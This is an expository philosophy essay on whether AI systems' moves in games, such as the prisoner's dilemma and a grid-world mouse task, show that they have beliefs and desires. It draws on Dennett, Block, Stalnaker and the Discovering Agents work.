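# Do an AI system's moves in games show that it has beliefs and desires?

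## What it means to read beliefs and desires from actions

People usually explain what someone does by naming a desire and a belief. A woman runs for the bus because she wants to get home and thinks the bus is about to leave. People can explain moves in games the same way. Suppose a woman and a man play for points over several rounds, and in the third round she could take most of the points but leaves them to him. An onlooker may say that she wants him to cooperate later and expects him to return the favor. From this explanation, the onlooker can predict that she will stop conceding points if he never returns the favor, and that she will not concede any in the last round, when he can no longer return it.

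People also use beliefs and desires to explain the moves of computer programs. When a chess program gives up a pawn, a commentator says that it wants an open file. When a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) accepts the smaller share of a prize, an observer says that it expects a better offer next time. Philosophers have argued over whether such statements are literally true of a program or only a convenient way of talking about it since at least 1971, when Daniel Dennett used a chess computer as his example. The evidence now includes studies of learning agents in simulated worlds and 2026 experiments on language models. How much that evidence proves depends on what beliefs and desires are, and on what the program would have done if the game had been different.

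### Belief, desire and disposition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is to take it to be the case, with or without reflecting on it. Most of what a person believes never crosses her mind on a given day. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. A player who expects cooperation and is betrayed has therefore made a mistake, but losing a game does not make it a mistake to have wanted to win.

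A disposition is a readiness to do something under certain conditions. Salt in a dry jar has a disposition to dissolve, meaning that it would dissolve if someone dropped it in water. Likewise, a system's disposition to act is what it would do across a range of possible situations, including those that never arise.

In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, as dispositions to act. On his account, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. Because each state is defined in terms of the other, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes belief and desire as a "package deal" for anyone who ties them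 to behaviour in this way.

An observer can infer what someone desires from an action only by assuming something about what she believes, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that it will rain. She takes an umbrella only if she also thinks that it will keep her dry and does not want to get wet. Someone who likes getting wet may believe just as firmly that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home.

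Stalnaker added a condition about what causes a belief. Stanley explains in *"Assertion" and Intentionality* that, for Stalnaker, a belief is also a state that one is in, under optimal conditions, only if what is believed is true, and because it is true. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much the same way. A player's expectation of being repaid should therefore come at least partly from the other player's conduct. If the other player's record changes but the supposed expectation does not, something is wrong with using that expectation to explain the player's moves.

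### A game with numbers

Game theorists use "game" for any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's outcome depends on everyone's choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The best-known example of a game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who are each offered a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the other player's.

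| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player will do. Suppose the row player thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, so it is the best response to every belief. The same holds for the other player. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's. It is the only one in this game, and it gives each player 1 point, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated.

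A single round of this game is therefore a poor way to find out what a player believes. A player who wants points for herself will defect whether or not she trusts the other player.

In a repeated game, however, the same players play several rounds and can respond to earlier moves, so a player's best move can depend on what she believes about her opponent. Suppose there are two rounds, and she thinks her opponent is either a copier, who cooperates at first and then repeats her previous move, or someone who always defects. She should defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. Against the copier, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Against the constant defector, the same two plans earn 1 and 2. If she thinks the probability that he is a copier is *q*, her expected score is 1 + 7*q* if she cooperates first and 2 + 4*q* if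 she defects twice. Cooperating first is the better plan only if *q* is greater than one third.

An observer who assumes that she wants points for herself can thus infer from a cooperative first move that she thinks the chance that the other player is a copier is at least one in three. The inference fails without that assumption, because a player who wants the highest combined total will cooperate whatever she expects. Her cooperation raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if he defects. A selfish player who thinks a copier is likely enough therefore makes the same first move as a generous player. Their moves differ only in the second round, when the selfish player defects and the generous one cooperates again.

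In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule that specifies what a player would do at every point the game could reach, even those it is unlikely to reach. In the two-round dilemma, each player has five such points: the opening and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. A strategy is in effect a disposition to act, restricted to one game. Anyone who watches a single match sees the player act at only two of the five points and has to infer the rest.

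In a sequential game, one player moves after seeing what another has done. If the players of the dilemma take turns, the second player doesn't have to guess what the first will do. When the first player has cooperated, she chooses between 5 points for herself and 3 for each of them. Her choice is evidence of what she wants, and we need to assume very little about what she believes to interpret it. Interpreting the first player's choice requires more assumptions about beliefs, because the value of cooperating depends on how he expects her to respond.

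### What moves could show, on three theories

Suppose an AI system plays many such games and consistently behaves like someone who wants points and learns whom to trust. Philosophers disagree about whether this would show that it has beliefs and desires, because they disagree about what beliefs and desires are.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it is rational and has them. Dennett, one of the view's two best-known defenders, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it, assume that it will work as designed, or credit it with beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them. He called the third method the intentional stance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his position is that a system has beliefs when its behaviour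 is complex and hard to predict by the first two methods but falls into patterns that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately. Dennett accepted that a good enough chess machine would qualify.

Donald Davidson, the other main interpretationist, required more of a believer. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out, from conduct alone, what the speaker means and believes. In his view, a believer is a being with whom the interpreter could in principle succeed. A language model produces a great deal of speech for such an interpreter to work on, while a program that only moves chess pieces produces none.

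For an interpretationist, a system that played in the right pattern would thereby have beliefs and desires. No further fact about its machinery could overturn that verdict, though a better rival explanation of its play could. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing* that interpretationists such as Dennett rule out thermometers as believers by requiring that talk of beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Dennett and Davidson also accepted that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. If every possible continuation of the game fitted the selfish, hopeful player and the generous one equally well, they would think there was nothing left to discover about which one the system was.

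Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that when beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well, that behaviour is evidence that the system has them, at least for anyone with some confidence in interpretationism, even if they are not convinced of it. They discuss language models that invent names for new things, but the same reasoning applies to games. The strength of the evidence depends on the reader's initial confidence in interpretationism, and it is weak for a reader who is nearly sure that interpretationism is false.

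Dispositionalism is the view that to believe or desire something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions also to feel and think, in characteristic ways. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a person believes something if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a view like hers or Stalnaker's narrow dispositionalism because it doesn't refer to conscious experience. They think that on such a view even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that served its goals.

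Narrow dispositionalism also holds that behaviour constitutes the state, but it counts what the system would do in games that nobody has run, so actual moves are only a sample of the relevant behaviour. An old objection to both this view and interpretationism is that a machine that merely looked up its moves in an enormous table could produce the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different difficulty: a person's behaviour may not match her beliefs when she has reason to hide them, as a citizen of Moscow who disapproved of Stalin's purges did in 1937. A bluffing player is a milder case. The dispositionalist can reply that such a person would act on her real opinion if the stakes were different, so the observer again has to consider situations other than the actual one.

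Wide dispositionalists include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when an expectation fails. The leading example is Eric Schwitzgebel, who compares beliefs with personality traits in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. To be an extravert is to act, feel and think as extraverts do, and the brain's wiring matters only because it supports that pattern. He calls the position superficialism because it makes belief depend entirely on facts near the surface, which for him include inner experience as well as conduct. In his view, an entity with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer. He had already argued in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that a dispositional theory handles such in-between cases particularly well.

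Even a perfect record in games would not show whether a machine feels anything, which is Schwitzgebel's main question about it. He proposes the term "belief*" for what a system has when it behaves and moves between internal states in the right ways but nobody has settled whether it is conscious. Play could be good evidence of belief*. Desire raises a parallel problem on the hedonic theory, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also count as a wide view. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case, so a program that pursued points but could not feel pleasure would not want them.

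Representationalism is the view that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent something and play the right causal role in producing behaviour. Jerry Fodor set three conditions for these states. They must be capable of being true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; they must have causal powers; and the everyday generalisations about how people act on what they think and want must be largely true of them. Fred Dretske explained representation in terms of function. A system represents that something is so if it contains a part whose function is to enter a certain state only when that thing is so. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and steer them towards water with little oxygen, and on Dretske's account the magnets represent where that water lies. He did not think the bacteria have beliefs, because he held that belief requires a whole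 network of such parts, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

The disagreement is sharpest over a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves normally in every respect, but nobody knows what is inside his head. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists and interpretationists accept that judgment. A representationalist has to withhold it, or at least treat Rudolfo's behavior as a sign of inner states that he might turn out to lack. Shevlin (2026), in *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, draws the same contrast for machines. On a view like Fodor's, a system could behave in ways well described in terms of beliefs and desires while having neither.

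Fodor insisted on inner states because he thought everyday psychology predicts people so well that something in their heads must correspond to it. Schwitzgebel answers that people care about what others believe because they care about what others would do, feel and infer. If two friends matched in all those respects, he argues, we should say they believe the same things, whatever their inner workings. His answer is persuasive about how people use the word "believe", but it leaves open Fodor's question of what causes people to act, feel and infer as they do.

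On representationalism, then, moves in games can be evidence of beliefs and desires but do not constitute them. Moves still matter because an internal state must play the right role to count as a belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a representation qualifies if it does not guide behaviour stably across prompts. They also think that, for language models, the question may be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect all of a model's internal states, which they cannot do with a person.

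### How a language model makes a move

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the model first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result further. The model computes the probabilities from the final list for the last token. The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then adjust it using ratings of its answers to make it a useful conversation partner.

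An experimenter writes the rules and payoffs of a game into the prompt and asks the model for a move. Suppose the model gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.7 and "defect" 0.3. The program picks one at random using these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce cooperation in one session and defection in the next. Because a single answer is weak evidence of any disposition, experimenters normally collect many.

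The internal settings that a model acquired in training stay fixed while people use it, but the text it is given changes. An instance is a language model together with the text of one particular session. In a repeated game, the experimenter usually adds the result of each round to that text, which is how earlier moves influence later ones. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument that a thing that cannot revise its beliefs in light of evidence has none. They point out that an instance can adapt to examples and corrections within its session, even though the model's settings stay fixed.

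If anything holds the beliefs, it may therefore be the instance rather than the model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, as one reply to the objection that language models' answers shift with small changes in wording. Such beliefs would be short-lived. Shevlin observes that much of what a model picks up from a user lasts only as long as the text it is working on or, if the system has a memory, stays within that user's account. He does not take this to rule out belief, since people also form and drop beliefs about the weather or where their glasses are without much consequence.

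### Why games make a useful test

In ordinary life an observer has to guess both what a person wants and what she thinks. A game reduces the guesswork by stating the payoffs. The payoffs don't settle what the player desires, since a model told in its prompt that an outcome is worth 5 points may not play for points. Goldstein and Levinstein also warn that goals which come from a user's instructions are a doubtful basis for crediting the system with desires of its own. But for many games an experimenter can compute the exact best response of a player who wants points, for each belief the player might have, and compare it with the actual move.

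Games also let an experimenter change one feature while keeping the others fixed. In the single-round dilemma, for example, the experimenter can raise the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. If *p* is the probability a player assigns to the other player cooperating, cooperating is now worth 6*p* and defecting is still worth 1 + 4*p*. A player who wants points should therefore cooperate if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, and defect if she thinks it less likely. Her choice now depends on her expectation, which made no difference before. If the experimenter then gives her evidence that the other player is unreliable, she should cooperate less. If the experimenter instead renames the two actions J and F and leaves the payoffs unchanged, her choice should stay the same. A pattern of action has counterfactual stability if it persists when irrelevant features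 change and shifts in the expected direction when relevant ones do. An explanation by belief and desire predicts this stability, which a single match cannot establish, however well it is played.

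## The chess computer and the look-up table

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three methods, which he called stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, a player would trace the electrical energy from her typed move through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, for example that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

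Someone predicting the computer's moves from the design stance would ignore the circuits, read the program and follow its instructions by hand. This is feasible for a simple program, but Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

A player who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer does not need to know its wiring or program to predict its moves. She assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, and then looks for its best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate. Which move is best depends partly on the information she attributes to the machine. If she thinks it has information that she cannot see four moves ahead, she may expect it to set a trap beyond the point she can see.

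Predictions from the intentional stance are rough. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that they usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty. Narrowing the choice to three still helps an opponent a great deal, and she has no other workable way to predict a strong program's moves.

### What the chess computer shows

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires. The definition leaves open whether the system really has them. An opponent will make the same predictions whether she talks about the computer's beliefs or its store of information, and someone repairing the machine can take the physical stance without contradicting her. But Dennett insisted that the information must be available for use. A man who owns an encyclopaedia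 in a language he can't read possesses its contents in some sense, but not in a sense that would explain what he does.

Dennett observed that when people act against our expectations, we first revise our view of what they knew or how much they cared about each goal, and only later doubt that they are rational. This is a weakness of the method in any test based on games, because an observer who can revise without limit can fit beliefs and desires to any series of moves. If the computer loses its queen, he can say that it overlooked the threat or that it was preparing a sacrifice. Good predictions support his explanation only if he settles on the beliefs and desires before predicting moves he has not seen.

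In a later essay about Fodor's work, Dennett quoted a designer of chess programs who said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who accepted it could plan to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program encoded that goal. The early queen moves resulted from many other instructions working together.

On a view like Fodor's, the program did not have this belief, because nothing inside it represented the idea that the queen should come out early. Dennett thinks that a regularity in behaviour can be real even if no inner sentence matches it. In *Real Patterns*, he compares such regularities to the principles of aerodynamics, which the shape of a bird's wing fits although nothing in the bird represents them. The comparison explains how the queen moves could be regular, but it does not settle whether "belief"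 is the right word for what lies behind them. A representationalist can call the early queen a habit of the program while accepting that the program represents where the pieces are.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ten years after Dennett's paper, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a machine meant to show that sensible behaviour is not enough for a mind. Block's argument concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first improved the idea that a machine is intelligent if it passes, by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those the judge doesn't make. By "intelligent" he meant capable of thought or reason, not clever.

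Block's machine works from a list of conversations. People can type only a finite number of them in an hour, so a huge team of programmers writes out all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. In a more economical version, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calls this a strategy tree, and it is a strategy in the game theorist's sense. A chess version would hold one move for every series of moves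 the opponent could make.

Block's argument runs as follows.

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly is enough for intelligence, then anything with that capacity is intelligent, however it produces its replies.
2. The look-up machine is logically possible, and it has the capacity.
3. The look-up machine is not intelligent.
4. The capacity is therefore not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

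Block's argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine is not intelligent. He says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because every clever reply is one that a programmer thought of. He supports this with a story in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who saw only one board would think Jones was a genius. Once we know his method, his moves are no longer evidence of any skill at chess.

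Block accepted that intelligent beings could work differently from humans. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument also did not depend on the programmers' role. He thought a look-up machine that came into existence by accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

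Block was writing about intelligence, not belief and desire as such. He thought older objections had already defeated attempts to define those two states by behaviour. One of these objections is that the same belief leads to different actions in people with different desires, as in the umbrella example. Stalnaker avoids this objection by defining belief and desire together, but the look-up machine is still a problem for his definition. A machine with a table covering every line of play in chess would always act as if it wanted to win and saw how to do so. If the machine cannot think, it is hard to see how it could have beliefs, and if it has none, neither interpretationism nor narrow dispositionalism can be right.

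### Can a defender of behaviour answer Block?

Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The list would hold 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case.

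This reply counts against defining intelligence by behaviour, but not against using behaviour as evidence of it. No such table exists, so an hour of sensible conversation is good evidence that something other than pure look-up produced it. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing similarly, arguing that he meant his test to work in the actual world and never offered it as a definition.

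According to Block, Dennett proposed adding this practical limit to the account of intelligence, so that sensible replies show intelligence only if the system produces them without an explosive growth in search. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was hard to state, because requiring a system only to postpone the explosion for long enough might admit a cleverly trimmed table, while requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude human beings.

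*Real Patterns* also discusses economy, but in the description of behaviour rather than in the machinery. Dennett imagines a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer bits. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

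Dennett applies this to a chess player built in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about 10^13 such cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. She could instead work out White's best move and predict that the computer will play it. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but she would do far less work. For Dennett, the pattern of beliefs and desires is real because such shortcuts succeed.

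A chess version of Block's machine also passes by that measure. Its stored moves are good, so saying that it wants checkmate and sees the threats summarises an astronomically long list in a few words. Dennett's criterion therefore gives no reason to deny that the table has beliefs. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to look at how compactly the machine stores its information. McDermott describes a proposal of this kind by Dowe and Hájek, who would require a program that passes the Turing test to be of reasonable size as well, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

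An interpretationist can also accept that the table has beliefs and desires, and McDermott gives a reason to think this is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. Software could convert it into a table automatically, much as programmers use more memory to make a program faster, and nobody would have to invent any replies. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program. He thinks people find this incredible because they picture the small routine that searches the table and forget the table itself.

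His argument shows that a look-up table need not merely repeat the intelligence of the people who wrote it. But it assumes that the conversion preserves mental states, and Block would deny that, because the conversion removes the kind of processing he thinks a mind needs. A third reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is easiest to accept if the judge may keep talking after the stored hour of conversation runs out, but Block points out that people cannot pass tests of unlimited length either.

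### Ten moves out of 1,023

Block and his critics are discussing everything a system would do, but a real observer sees very little of that. Block notes that even passing the Turing test does not prove that a system is disposed to pass it, since it may have passed by accident. In a repeated game, we can count how much of a system's possible behavior remains unseen.

Take a prisoner's dilemma that lasts ten rounds, and a player whose moves depend only on what her opponent has done so far. Her strategy needs one instruction for the opening. It needs two for the second round, because the opponent may have cooperated or defected in the first, and four for the third. The number doubles each time, so the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023. (The two-round game described earlier had five decision points, not three, because that count also distinguished the player's own earlier moves.)

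One match reaches ten of these points, one in each round. The other 1,013 instructions could each be "cooperate" or "defect", so 2^1013 strategies, or about 10^305, fit the record of the match exactly.

Three strategies are well known. In the first, a player always cooperates, whatever the opponent does. In tit for tat, which the copier used in the two-round game, a player cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's previous move. In grim trigger, a player cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects in every later round. Against an opponent who cooperates for ten rounds, each strategy produces ten cooperative moves and a score of 30 points.

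Now suppose that the opponent defects in round 4 only.

| | Rounds 1–4 | Round 5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Round 5 separates the player who always cooperates from the other two. Round 6 separates tit for tat from grim trigger, but only because the opponent went back to cooperating in round 5. If he had kept defecting, those two strategies would have produced the same moves to the end. A single defection in round 9 would have been too late to distinguish tit for tat from grim trigger, and one in round 10 would have been too late to distinguish any of the three.

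These differences affect what we can say about the player's mind. If she goes on cooperating after the defection, she may care about her opponent's points. If she retaliates once and then forgives, she may want points and think he will respond to a warning. If she never cooperates again, she may have decided that he can't be trusted. The match against the constant cooperator supports all three descriptions equally, so an observer who picked one from that match alone would have been guessing.

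The second match still leaves most of the strategy unknown. Its first four decisions are the same as in the first match, because the player chooses her move in round 4 before she sees the defection. It therefore adds six new decisions, for a total of sixteen out of 1,023. If we say that she plays tit for tat, we predict the other 1,007 from a one-sentence rule. Dennett has this kind of compression in mind, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

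An experimenter can check the prediction without playing out the whole tree, because she controls the opponent's moves and can steer the game to any point. Suppose she picks sixty of the 1,023 points at random and finds that the player follows tit for tat at every one. If the player departed from the rule at five percent of the points, the chance of this result would be 0.95^60, or less than one in twenty. A player who chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, would need several trials at each point. The sample should include unusual histories, such as an opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection, since a player may follow a rule only in common situations.

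### Situations too new to have been stored

Even checking all 1,023 points would not rule out a look-up table. If each instruction takes one bit, the whole strategy fits into 128 bytes. Block's machine is impossibly large, but this game is so small that size does not exclude a look-up table here.

Larger games make storage harder. If a chess opponent had thirty legal moves at every turn, a table that covered her first twenty moves would need more than 10^29 entries. An experimenter can get a similar effect in a small game by altering the payoffs, the number of rounds or the rules, because there are far too many combinations for anyone to have written down an answer to each. No finite test would expose Block's imaginary table, which by definition has an entry for everything the tester could try. But a real system has limited memory, so it must at some point do something other than retrieve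 an answer.

Language models make this a practical problem. They learn from text that includes a lot of writing about famous games, such as textbook solutions of the prisoner's dilemma, praise of tit for tat, and annotated chess matches. A model that plays such a game well may be reproducing what people wrote about it. If so, its good moves are evidence about the writers' beliefs and desires, much as Jones's moves were evidence about the grandmasters.

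The rival explanation can combine storage with simple tricks. Block also described a machine with a fairly small set of stored conversations and tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 psychiatrist program, which picked out words such as "father" and printed a stock reply. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss sceptics who similarly claim that language models memorise huge amounts of text and use shallow shortcuts to apply it to new questions.

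Goldstein and Levinstein reply that networks can learn more than their examples. They cite a network that learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder, as with hours on a clock. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on both, and it then lost the parts that had stored the answers. They also cite a network trained on the board game Othello, which played equally well in a quarter of the game that its training data left out. These results show that training can produce a general method even when memorisation would also fit the data. But each network learned one narrow task, and the researchers knew exactly which examples it had seen. We cannot infer from either result how a commercial chatbot chooses its move in a game that thousands of authors have discussed.

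The kind of novelty in a test also matters. Lederman and Mahowald describe a very simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it can produce one about Barack Obama that nobody has written before, without working anything out. A model could likewise handle a prisoner's dilemma with new names for the players by finding the familiar discussion and changing the names. Success under new names shows that the model can match the new text to the old, but it may have done nothing more.

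A better test makes the familiar answer wrong. Suppose the experimenter keeps the story of the two prisoners but raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 2. If *p* is again the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is now worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, and defecting is worth 1 + 4*p*. Cooperating is better by one point whatever the player expects the other to do, so a player who wants points should cooperate, while a model that repeats the textbook answer will defect.

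The experimenter also needs to test the original game, because a model that cooperates whatever the payoffs would pass the altered version too. Someone who wants points for herself defects in the one-round original and cooperates in the altered game. If a model does the same, and its moves also change with the best move across many other sets of payoffs, stored discussions of the prisoner's dilemma no longer explain its play.

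## A mouse in a grid world: would it act otherwise if its actions had other effects?

If a model's moves change to match the best move as the payoffs vary across many games, the model is responding to what its actions lead to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent by this kind of response, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, much like a strategy in game theory.

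Kenton and colleagues count a firm as an agent because it sets its prices to make a profit and would set different prices if its customers reacted to them differently. They don't count a rock as an agent, even if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it would stay that size if the pipe were wider.

### Moving the cheese

Their simplest example is a grid world, a simulated board of squares, with three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse lands on the side it chose, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility, or payoff, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

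If the mouse goes right, it may land on the right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left. A mouse that wants cheese and knows these odds goes right, but so does a mouse that always turns right.

To tell them apart, an experimenter changes the odds and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the new ones. If she puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, going left succeeds 70 percent of the time. If she leaves the cheese mostly on the right but makes the mouse slip three times out of four, going left is again better, because the mouse usually ends up on the right. The table gives the best choice in each case.

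| | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse seldom slips | Right | Left |
| Mouse usually slips | Left | Right |

The mouse that always turns right makes the wrong choice in two of the four cases. A mouse that heads for the cheese but ignores the ice makes the wrong choice in the cases where it usually slips.

Kenton and colleagues use the term "mechanisms" for the odds of slipping, the odds for the cheese's location and the mouse's policy, because each determines how one part of the situation depends on others. The experimenter has to change a mechanism for a whole series of trials. If she secretly moved the cheese in a single trial after the mouse had finished learning, the mouse could not know, and its going right as usual would be no evidence that it isn't an agent.

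The mouse adapts both to the ice, which affects where it lands, and to the odds for the cheese. To test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter gives out cheese at random, wherever the mouse lands. If the mouse no longer adapts when she changes the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. She then puts the cheese back on the board and carries the mouse to a random square, whatever it chooses. If it stops adapting to the odds for the cheese, it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve. Given these results, Kenton and colleagues classify the mouse's choice as a decision, getting the cheese as its utility, and its position as neither.

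The classification depends on what the experimenter records. If she had recorded the mouse's position but not the cheese, the same procedure would have labelled the position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes.

These experiments come close to testing a belief and a desire separately. Changing the odds for the cheese shows whether the mouse's expectations follow the facts, and handing out cheese at random shows what it wanted. But a mouse could pass by repeating whichever turn had brought it cheese most often, without any belief about where the cheese was. Kenton and colleagues would count that mouse as an agent too. A representationalist would want more evidence, for example that the mouse changed direction the first time it saw someone move the cheese, before going that way had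 brought it any cheese.

### When several players adapt to each other

The same experiments can reveal more than one agent. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which decisions respond to which utilities. She then assigns each decision to the same agent as the utilities it responds to.

Kenton and colleagues apply this to a common type of learning program with two parts. A critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If the actions begin to have different effects while the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor keeps choosing the same actions. If the critic is free to learn, it changes its estimates. The procedure therefore identifies two agents, an actor that aims for high estimates and a critic that aims for accurate ones.

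The procedure fails in some games. If a person and a robot helper receive the same payoff, it treats them as a single agent. It also misses a player who benefits only because others know what she is like. Suppose none of her moves affects her own payoff, but her partner has learned that she is generous and adopts a generous policy in return. When the experimenter holds her partner's policy fixed, her generosity brings her no benefit, so the procedure does not classify her choice as a decision. This problem does not arise if her partner sees her move before choosing his own, because her move then affects her payoff through his.

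Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and utilities, but only if every agent plays a best response after every change. Language models often make mistakes and choose partly at random. An experimenter can still look for adaptation in such players, but she may miss some of it or see it where there is none.

### Retraining, or learning within a session

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs that learn from rewards the same way. Training in a different environment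 would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy won't adapt.

A language model's settings are also frozen after training. If adaptation has to come from retraining, only the model and its training process together are an agent. That would tell us little about the beliefs behind a particular move, since nobody retrains the model during a game.

An instance, however, can change how it plays without retraining. Suppose an experimenter has a language model play the mouse and tells it the result of each trial. After twenty trials with the cheese mostly on the right, she starts putting it mostly on the left. If the model switches to going left after a few failures, the instance has adapted. She could also tell the model about the change. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is an easy way to inform human beings.

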